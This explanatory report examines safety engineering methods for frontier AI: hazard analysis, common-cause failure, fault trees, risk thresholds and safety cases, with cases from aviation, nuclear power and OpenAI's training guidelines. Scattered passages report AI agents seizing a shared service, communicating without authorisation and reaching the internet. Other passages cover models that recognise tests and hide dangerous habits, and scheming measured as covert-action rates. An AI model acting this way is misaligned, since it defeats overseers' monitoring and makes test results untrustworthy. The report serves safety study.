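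The objection most specific to AI is that nobody can draw the inside of a model as a control structure. Analysts can write down the rule by which Google's program adjusted quotas, but they cannot do the same for an agent that learned its behaviour in training. Mylius replies that STPA deals with the system around the model, where many hazards arise whatever the model is doing internally. The definition of a hazard supports him, since a hazard is never a state of the software, as a software engineer writes in *Thoughts on STAMP* (Surfing Complexity, 2020). For example, an open route out of a test network is dangerous whether or not anyone can explain why an agent would use it. Dobbe goes further and argues that companies should expect models to fail and should examine the measures that limit the damage.

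This reply is convincing for barriers, permissions and shutdown procedures, but less so when control depends on feedback about the model itself. The training lead in the worked example has to know whether a saved model has picked up dangerous habits. STPA can show that the company needs this information, but it cannot provide a reliable test for those habits. Agents can also create connections that are missing from the analysts' diagram, as OpenAI's did when separate runs began to communicate. Analysts can list unauthorised communication as a hazard, as Mylius did, but they will not know where in the diagram to look for it.

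Aviation authorities take System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) seriously. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, issued guidance on it in *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024). Specialists from ICAO, NASA and American, European and Brazilian regulators took part in the study reported in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), which examined whether STPA suits tasks such as aircraft development and certification. The report does not represent the policy of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which published it, and one of its two authors also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

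Both Mylius and Rismani's group show that analysts can use STPA to find plausible hazards in AI, and Google's engineers say they found real defects with it. This is reasonable evidence that the method improves the search for hazards. However, neither the AI studies nor Google's published accounts compare accident rates with and without STPA, so they do not show whether it reduces accidents. That also depends on whether the company fixes what the analysts find.

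It is hard to tell whether System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) prevents catastrophic accidents by comparing companies that use it with companies that don't, because such accidents are too rare and companies that adopt STPA may be more careful in other ways. Outages and near misses are common enough to study. A company could have two teams list the hazards in the same network, one using STPA and the other using its usual workshop, and seal both lists. A year later, it could check which list had anticipated more of the incidents that occurred.

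## How likely is a disaster when several safeguards stand in the way?

A company that cannot remove a hazard usually adds several safeguards, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Engineers call this defence in depth. The protection this gives depends less on the number of safeguards than on whether they fail for the same reasons.

### Slices of Swiss cheese

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese in a row. Each hole is a weakness, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Reason called some holes active failures, such as an engineer dismissing an alert. Others are latent conditions, which managers and designers create long before the accident, for example by leaving one person to judge every alert at night. The holes also open, close and move, so a safeguard that worked last month may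 not work today.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends defence in depth for general-purpose AI and compares it to protection against infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing are all imperfect, but together they can prevent many infections. The report adds that such methods are unlikely to be enough on their own.

Kroll and colleagues object that the Swiss cheese model treats failures as random, when they depend on the structure of the system. Reason's concept of latent conditions partly answers this objection, because it recognises that a single bad management decision can weaken several safeguards at once, which simply counting the safeguards would not reveal.

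### What one shared cause does to the odds

Suppose a company tests an AI agent with four safeguards in place: an isolated network, limits on what the agent may do, an automatic monitor and an engineer on call. Each fails one time in ten when needed. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another, the chance that all four fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

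Now suppose that each safeguard still fails one time in ten, but a tenth of its failures come from one shared cause that disables all four at once. The probability of that shared cause is 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100. Each safeguard's remaining failures are independent and happen about nine times in 100, so the chance that all four coincide is 0.09⁴, or about 0.00007. The total probability of disaster is therefore 0.01007, or about one in 100, which is a hundred times higher than before.

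Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It also limits what a company gains by adding more safeguards:

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

With four safeguards in place, six more would achieve almost nothing. Halving the shared cause would cut the risk to about one in 200.

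*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for combining many imperfect safety techniques instead of relying on a single one that fails one time in 100. Its figure of one in 10 billion is the chance that ten techniques all fail when each fails one time in 10. This assumes that they fail independently, which the paper goes on to question. If a tenth of each technique's failures came from a cause shared by all ten, they would all fail together about one time in 100, as often as the single technique.

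These odds also cover only a single attempt, and an agent working on a hard task may try hundreds of approaches. If it made 1,000 independent attempts against four fully independent safeguards, the chance that at least one attempt got past all four would be almost 10 percent.

### What safeguards at an AI company have in common

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write software, monitor agents and look for flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that models from one family may share blind spots. If one model writes a flaw into a program, the model defending the program may miss it and the model testing the program may never look for it. The paper cites research on many pairs of models, which found that more capable models make more similar errors and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A company that upgrades its agent and its monitor together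 could therefore get a better monitor that is less independent of the agent.

Tests can share a cause of failure too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now distinguish tests from real use more often. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, it may pass every test of its behaviour, however many the company runs.

Safeguards may also depend on the same infrastructure. If the alerts, activity logs and command to stop a run all go through one internal service, a fault in that service disables all three. OpenAI's agents took control of a shared service in July 2026, which is a reason to find out in advance what else relies on such a service.

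Pressure to meet a release date leaves less time to test the model, review the results and repair the faults, so several safeguards weaken at the same time. Similarly, before USS Thresher was lost, the navy allowed inspections of the pipe joints only if they did not delay the ship.

Sometimes the shared cause is a single decision, such as OpenAI's choice to run its hacking test without several of the safeguards that protect its customers. Anyone who had treated those safeguards as independent would have overestimated the protection around the test. No AI company appears to have published an estimate of how often its safeguards fail together, so the figure of one-tenth in the calculation above is only an illustration.

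### Designing safeguards that fail separately

Safeguards add more protection when they are unlikely to fail together, so companies have a reason to spend money on making them independent. A monitor from another developer may add more protection than the company's own, even if it is a little weaker. Companies can also send alerts over a separate network. A second copy of the same safeguard adds much less because both copies can fail for the same reason, as the main and backup computers on the Ariane 5 rocket did.

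Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a dangerous action alone. The engineer who repairs a network should not also certify it, and an agent that writes a change to the training code should not approve that change. The navy's SUBSAFE programme applies this principle by assigning technical standards, schedules and audits to three different offices.

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program has only the access that a task requires, and only while the task lasts. This limits the damage even if every other safeguard fails. But people get annoyed at having to keep asking for permissions, and managers under pressure will be tempted to grant broad ones.

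A fail-safe default puts the system into a harmless state when something breaks or is unclear. For example, a training run can stop automatically if its monitor stops reporting. AI companies have an advantage here because a training run, unlike an aircraft in mid-air, can usually stop.

The most effective measure is to remove the hazard. Kroll and colleagues prefer designs in which the dangerous state cannot occur, because then nobody has to control it. If a test network has no internet connection, it doesn't matter how often the safeguards on that connection would have failed. Agents then cannot practise on the live web, though for many tasks the company could give them stored copies of web pages.

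### Fault trees

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers estimate the chance of an accident by breaking it down into smaller events whose chances they know better. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's two main tools. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with a first failure and follows what happens as each safeguard works or doesn't.

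Here is a small fault tree with invented figures. The accident is that an agent under test connects to outside computers and nobody stops it in time.

| Event | Chance per test |
|---|---|
| The test network has an open route to the internet | 5% |
| The agent uses the route, if there is one | 20% |
| No alert reaches the engineer | 10% |
| The engineer receives the alert but lets the test continue | 20% |
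| The engineer orders a halt but the command fails | 5% |

The response fails if any one of the last three events happens, so they meet at what engineers call an OR gate. The chance that all three parts of the response work is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 68.4 percent, so the response fails 31.6 percent of the time. The accident requires an open route, an agent that uses it and a failed response, so these meet at an AND gate. The chance of all three is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.316, or about 0.003, which is one accident in roughly 300 tests. A company that ran 50 such tests a year would have about a 15 percent chance of an accident each year.

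The tree can also help the company decide what to fix. Perfect alerts would reduce the risk by only about a quarter, because the engineer might still let the test continue. Halving the number of open routes would halve the risk.

But multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the events are independent. Suppose the company uses the same map of the network to set up its barriers and alerts. An error in the map could then leave a route both open and unwatched. If alerts failed 60 percent of the time when a route was open, instead of 10 percent, the risk would more than double, to about one in 140. The analyst also can't include events that nobody has thought of, so the search for hazards, with STPA or another method, has to come first.

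### The record in nuclear power

The first large application of these methods was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island.

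The Three Mile Island accident cast doubt on the study's estimate but supported its method. The study had found that small leaks and operator errors were a greater danger than a large pipe break, which had worried regulators most. The accident began with a small leak that operators misunderstood.

The cores of at least five large power reactors have melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, or five times the study's rate. The comparison is rough, because the study analysed two American plants and one of the five reactors was at Chernobyl, which had a very different design. Three of the others melted at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, after a single tsunami flooded almost all of the plant's emergency generators. An analyst who assumed that the generators would fail independently would have badly underestimated the risk to all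 three reactors.

Nuclear engineers still use the method, partly because it shows them where a plant is weakest. They can draw on decades of recorded failure rates for a reactor's many pumps and valves. But Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that nobody can divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates, and that a model may fail in ways its designers never considered.

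### What the estimates for AI are made of

Wisakanto and colleagues replace exact probabilities with broad bands. Their assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, its connections to the world and the areas of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from systems that fail and from systems that succeed at something nobody wanted. To estimate how likely a harm is, they multiply the chance that the capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. They judge each of these chances with the help of test results and reference examples. The group chose breadth over precision, and it provides a method and a workbook but no figure for a particular model.

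*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a company first state how much risk it will tolerate, for example as the highest acceptable chance per year of a given amount of damage. The company would then set a threshold for the AI model's abilities, such as its score on a hacking test, and a standard that the safeguards must meet once the model crosses that threshold. A risk model connects the three. Its numbers would come largely from experts, who might be asked what task an AI model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of attacking a large company by ten percentage points. This paper too offers a framework and does not estimate the present risk.

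Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the annual damage from nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The figures for a world without AI came from threat reports, past cases and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they assessed only one kind of attack, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight kinds, the researchers had an AI model play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

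By the models' estimates, the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Where humans and simulated experts both made estimates, the humans expected a much larger increase, sometimes more than ten times larger. The risk seemed to fall in the other two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the gap between the human and simulated estimates is a good reason to follow that advice. Jackson and colleagues also see a danger of circular reasoning when AI models estimate the risks of AI. An estimator and the model it assesses might share a blind spot, just as an agent and its monitor might.

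Human experts have biases too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that they may give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure. Estimates made soon after the Hugging Face break-in might therefore be too high for that kind of accident and too low for others.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to put different companies' limits on one scale, expected damage in dollars. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They acknowledge that nearly all the other inputs, including the number of attacks and the effect of restricting access to a model, are their own assumptions. They concluded that public access to a model able to carry out a simulated network attack from beginning to end could add more than $1 billion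 a year in expected damage, even if cybercrime now costs only $100 billion. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5 percent of the public level. This implies expected damage of about $67 billion a year with full public access, a figure that could change greatly with the assumptions. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

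Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, identify two weaknesses in most of these models. The models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so they tend to give a lower bound on the total risk. Most also treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified, because an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the next. Even a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the chance of one event can depend on others. These would represent the connections properly, but researchers still have to build a large enough network and find a number for every link.

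### Why a clean record proves little

A company could set these models aside and cite its record, but releasing 20 AI models without a catastrophe rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only risks above about 14 percent per release. This calculation assumes that every release carries the same risk, p, and that the releases are independent. The chance of 20 clean releases is then (1 − p)²⁰, which equals 5 percent when p is about 14 percent. At that level of risk, about one company in 20 would still have a clean record after 20 releases.

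This is an upper limit, not a best guess, and there may be other reasons to think the risk is much lower. But the company would need 299 clean releases to bring the limit below 1 percent. The assumption that every release carries equal risk also favours the company, because each new model can usually do more than the last, and twenty safe releases of weaker models are weak evidence that a stronger one is safe.

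Small numbers of attempts cause the same difficulty in tests. Anterola and colleagues list three models that never completed the simulated network attack as having less than a 5 percent chance of success, though two had only 10 attempts each and the third had 15. By the calculation above, a model with no successes in 10 attempts could still have up to a 26 percent chance of success, and one with none in 15 could have up to 18 percent. They are more careful about a result of two successes in ten, which they say is consistent with anything from about 3 to 56 percent.

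A company can learn more by testing its safeguards than by waiting for a catastrophe. If it ran 300 drills without a missed alert, it could be 95 percent confident that alerts fail less than 1 percent of the time under the conditions of the drill. It would also have to test several safeguards together, because separate drills cannot reveal a cause that would make them fail together.

### When one accident outweighs all the others

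Records of ordinary incidents can also misrepresent the average loss. Suppose 99 out of every 100 incidents cost $1 million and one costs $1 billion. The average is about $11 million per incident, and the large one accounts for 91 percent of it. A company that has had 50 incidents has a 60 percent chance of having had no large one. The average calculated from its records would then be $1 million, about one-eleventh of the true figure.

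The ransomware estimates by Murray and colleagues have a long tail of extreme damage. In the human experts' distribution, more than three quarters of the outcomes are below the average. The tail grew longer when the experts considered more capable AI. A company that planned for a typical year would therefore be planning for much less than the expected loss.

In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, Hendrycks (2024) argues that competent risk management has to consider rare, severe events. He also discusses black swans, which are essentially unpredictable events. The probabilities in a fault tree cannot account for events nobody has imagined, which is another reason to limit in advance how much damage any system could do.

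### How much risk is acceptable?

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a miner's death, the courts have interpreted this to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose a safeguard would lower the annual chance of a $1 billion loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, preventing an expected loss of $5 million a year. If it cost $2 million a year, the company would clearly have to install it. If it cost $6 million a year, the company would probably still have to, because the cost would only slightly exceed the benefit.

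The British safety regulator also uses numerical limits. It treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year as generally intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. For a single industrial site, it regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated chance is above one in 5,000 per year.

In American aviation, catastrophic failures, which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely, must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight. The limit applies to each type of failure separately, so the total risk for an aircraft can be higher. Which limit applies depends on how the manufacturer classifies the failure. Boeing rated a fault in the 737 MAX's MCAS program as less than catastrophic, so the strictest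 limit did not apply. For nuclear plants, the US regulator uses a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

No frontier AI company or regulator appears to have set a comparable limit. Campos and colleagues found in February 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly stated how much risk it would tolerate. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described the industry's thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI defines its hacking thresholds by what a model can do, Google DeepMind's threshold refers to added harm "at severe scale" without a figure, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no threshold for hacking.

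California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, comes closest to the British rule. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That is close to the size of accident the British rule covers, but the California law sets no limit on how likely such an accident may be. It penalises a company for breaking its own safety framework, whatever level of risk the framework allows. The European Union's code of practice asks companies to estimate and model risk with "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define those methods.

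Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the limit through a democratic process, since the public bears much of the risk. Their example of a limit is a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over ten years, that would allow a 65 percent chance of at least one such attack. Many people would find this far too high, and stating the limit as a number lets them see that and object.

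### The case against numbers

Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply low failure probabilities, sometimes supplied by the part's manufacturer, and ignore the risk because the result is so small. The space shuttle is the best-known case. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

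A risk calculation can look rigorous but mean very little if it is based on a single disaster. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) analyses the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after faulty new software went live. The paper assumes a maximum loss of $500 million and a level of automation of 0.9, divides the actual loss by the product of the two, and concludes that each software release had a 98 percent chance of failing. This treats the loss from one disaster as the average loss per release, so the answer would still be 98 percent if the firm had released software 100 times before without trouble.

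A more detailed model does not necessarily give a better estimate. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop doubted whether complicated models were worthwhile with such poor data, because the extra detail can make a guess look accurate. They also see no way yet to check the models against real events, since the catastrophes being modelled have not happened and records of near misses are poor.

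Defenders of numerical estimates reply that a company cannot avoid making one. If it releases a model, it has decided that the risk is low enough, and Campos and colleagues point out that its choice of safeguards then implies a tolerance for risk that outsiders cannot see. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to disprove, whereas people can compare a forecast of ten times more damage with what happens. The shuttle example supports both sides. The managers' figure was absurd, but because NASA had stated it, Feynman could compare it with the engineers' figure and ask why they differed by a factor of a thousand.

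The reply is convincing for ranges stated with their assumptions, but it does not justify treating a weak estimate as proof that an AI model is safe enough to release. Jackson and colleagues suggest that rough risk models are more useful for comparing safeguards, since two of them may give different totals for the damage but still show the same measure reducing it most. In the fault tree above, halving the number of open routes does more good than perfect alerts unless missed alerts cause more than about half of the failed responses. A company could find out whether they do from a few dozen drills, even without a reliable estimate of the chance of a disaster.

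## Should a company have to prove safety before it proceeds?

A safety decision depends on who has the burden of proof as well as on the estimated risk. Before the Challenger launch, the burden fell on the engineers who wanted to wait. In some British industries, the law puts it on the company, which may not operate until it has made a convincing argument, called a safety case, that its system is safe. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AI companies should have to produce something similar before they continue training their most capable models.

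### Claim, context, argument and evidence

A safety case begins with a claim about what is safe. The context covers the conditions under which the claim holds, such as the system's version, surroundings and use. The evidence consists of test results, inspections and records, and the argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim.

Authors sometimes leave out the argument linking evidence to a claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found this fault in a published template about an AI system's hacking ability. The template placed evidence directly under the claim that the system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence was enough.

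Take again the company that trains a model by letting agents practise break-ins on a closed network. It claims that the agents will not damage anyone else's computers during the run. The context is the current model, 500 agents and the network as it was configured on Monday. The company argues that agents can do no damage outside unless they leave the network, that they have no way to leave, and that staff would quickly stop any agent that did. This gives three smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

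| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The network has no route to the internet | An engineer who did not build the network checked it on Monday | Someone changes the network on Tuesday |
| Agents cannot open a route themselves (weakest link) | The previous model attacked the network for two weeks and did not get out | The new model finds a flaw that the previous one missed |
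| Staff would stop the run within 15 minutes of an escape | Staff succeeded in all 40 drills | The drills all took place in office hours |

The claim that agents cannot open a route is the weakest because its evidence comes from a different model. Few readers would have asked which model was used if the company had reported only that its network withstood two weeks of attack. The company could strengthen the claim by having the newest saved version of the model attack the network before each stage of training. The drills are better evidence, though 40 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7 percent.

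### What changed after Piper Alpha

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The offshore oil industry had to adopt them after Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the disaster probably began with a pump whose safety valve the day shift had removed for maintenance. Workers had covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. When another pump failed that evening, the night shift started the first pump, not knowing its valve was missing, and the escaping gas exploded. The platform had a system of written permits to pass on such information, but staff had stopped following it strictly.

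A government inspector had visited the platform in June and found little wrong. Cullen thought such inspections were too superficial to test how a company managed safety. He recommended requiring every operator to show the regulator that it had identified and controlled the major hazards of its installation. The government made this a legal duty in 1992, and by November 1995 the regulator had accepted a safety case for every installation in British waters.

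Under the older rules, the state prescribed equipment and procedures, and inspectors looked for violations. A company could follow every rule and still run a dangerous platform. The new duty sets a goal and leaves the company to show how it will meet that goal. This makes sense when the company understands its system better than the state does, but the regulator still needs enough expertise to recognise a bad argument.

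No fire or explosion on a British platform has since killed nearly as many people. But such disasters were already rare, and the government also moved enforcement to a different regulator, so the record can't show how much the safety cases contributed.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

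Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people working on it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, yet the ministry's team believed the work was complete. QinetiQ endorsed the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss.

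Safety engineers call this kind of failure "paper safety". The Nimrod had an independent adviser, so formal independence is not enough. A reviewer also needs the time and access to check the work and the freedom to reject it. The people who write a safety case have to search for evidence that would disprove their claim. If the Nimrod team had done this, they would have treated every open hazard as a reason to withhold approval. The writers also have to revise the case after each change to the system. The air force had hurriedly added air-to-air refuelling to the Nimrod during the Falklands War of 1982, which gave fuel a new way to escape near the hot pipe, and nobody properly examined the combination for more than 20 years.

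### Safety cases for AI models

Researchers began to adapt the method to frontier AI in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. That year Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument. A company can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one. For much more powerful systems, it might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. The UK's AI Security Institute researched safety cases and published templates for some of these arguments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety policies.

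Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, compared work on AI safety cases with established practice. Their main criticism is that most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished, and the developer then argues that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout their design, and a test with birds is only one of many checks. The 2024 proposals justified safety cases by their use in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. If the AI versions leave out most of what those industries do, the industries' record is no reason to expect the same benefits in AI.

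The AI researchers have a partial reply. Clymer's group wrote that its framework could be adapted to decisions about training, and Buhl and colleagues defined development to include design, training and fine-tuning. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge these passages but find them too brief. A better reply would be that aircraft engineers know which design choices make an engine safe, while nobody knows this for a large AI model, so the argument for safety has to rely more on tests. Even so, developers control some relevant choices, such as whether to train a model on information about making weapons.

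Another criticism concerns organisations. Feakins and colleagues read a later paper by Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments from a company's culture matter only for AI systems with limited abilities. They suggest instead that the safety of a capable and opaque model depends more on the organisation around it. The Hugging Face break-in supports their view, because OpenAI's staff had warnings and still let the tests continue.

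They also question which hazards a case should cover. Clymer's group considered only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face break-in was far below both thresholds. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms, but a safety case limited to catastrophes could omit an open route to the internet until a model was capable enough to do enormous damage through it.

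Feakins and colleagues' objection to "risk cases" is less convincing. Clymer's group suggested that reviewers read each safety case alongside a second document arguing that the system is too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Haddon-Cave did want to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. But he was proposing a new name for the same document, while Clymer's group proposed a second document written by an opponent, so the ministry's rejection of his idea is weak evidence against theirs.

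Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case of their own as a diagram. It starts from the goal that the system causes no catastrophe, then considers two dangers: a model that hides its real aims, and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each, they list controls during development, at release and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research, so the sketch shows how to organise such an argument but doesn't test whether any company could make it succeed.

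### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's existing *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company assesses risk under Californian and European law, applies to models it has released and in some cases to models it uses internally. On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed applying safety requirements earlier, with structured safety documentation required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (the reward-based stage of training) continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

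The documentation has to cover three subjects, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn: training, containment and monitoring. During training, staff should find and fix flawed tasks that reward a model for cheating, and should track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. For containment, the company has to isolate the agents and keep attacking its own barriers to find weaknesses. Monitoring has to catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

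Another member of staff then looks for weaknesses in the case and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior research and safety leaders review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new discovery, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company has to start a plan to pause every affected run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the company should be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model, for instance to produce training data, so it can remove the effects.

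On paper, these rules meet the conditions that the Nimrod's safety case failed. They meet the condition of independence least well, because the author, the dissenter and the leaders all work for OpenAI, whereas an offshore operator has to satisfy a regulator that can reject its case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or release. Feakins and colleagues warn against treating stages separately like this, because decisions at one stage affect the dangers at the next.

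OpenAI had already begun to ask for evidence before proceeding. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company put its largest planned training run on hold until smaller experiments had produced more evidence of alignment (that the model behaves as its developers intend). OpenAI disclosed in November that it had halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September, after a model in training got limited access to the internet.

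OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. It also says that frontier training should have no live internet access. It says only that the company's safety advisory group "may" review these decisions. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a complete safety case for any training run, so outsiders cannot tell whether its cases resemble what Cullen proposed or the paperwork produced for the Nimrod.

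Some outsiders may soon be able to. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. As Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes, they will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
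- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Staff could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

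### Looking for reasons to say yes

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence in favour and explain away the rest. Leveson raised this objection to safety cases in 2011, and the people who assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" are an example. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe, which is how STPA and other hazard analyses work. A safety case can use the results of these analyses, provided its writers do not choose the hazards to suit the argument.

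A dissent report should help for the same reason, but only if the dissenter has enough time and does not depend on the training team for promotion. OpenAI also plans to hold the leaders of a training run responsible for its safety case in their performance reviews. This would give them a reason to make the run safe, and perhaps also to overstate the strength of the case.

Outside reviewers have less at stake than the company. METR (2025) examined Anthropic's written argument that its models were unlikely to carry out sabotage leading to a catastrophe. The argument covered nine ways this might happen, including hidden flaws in code and poisoned training data for later models. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. METR's agreement is better evidence than Anthropic's opinion of its own models, although Anthropic framed the argument that METR examined.

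External assessors can also be too reluctant to criticise the companies they assess. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim about a company when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but it wants clearer standards for what assessors and the public get to see.

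A simple check on any such process is to count how often it ends in refusal. If a company approves 30 safety cases in a row and no dissent report changes a plan, it is more likely that nobody is testing the arguments than that every run was safe.

### Models that recognise a test

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model may have recognised the test. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous habit. Its tests would reveal the habit 90 percent of the time, and a model without the habit would always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it has the habit falls to about 1 percent. But if there is also a 50 percent chance that a model with the habit would recognise the tests and hide the habit, the tests would reveal it only 45 percent of the time, and a pass would lower the chance only to about 6 percent.

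*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider a set of rules against covert behaviour before acting. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted the results. Feakins and colleagues cite this reduction as an example of the evidence that a safety case could use, though an honest case would also have to include OpenAI's warning.

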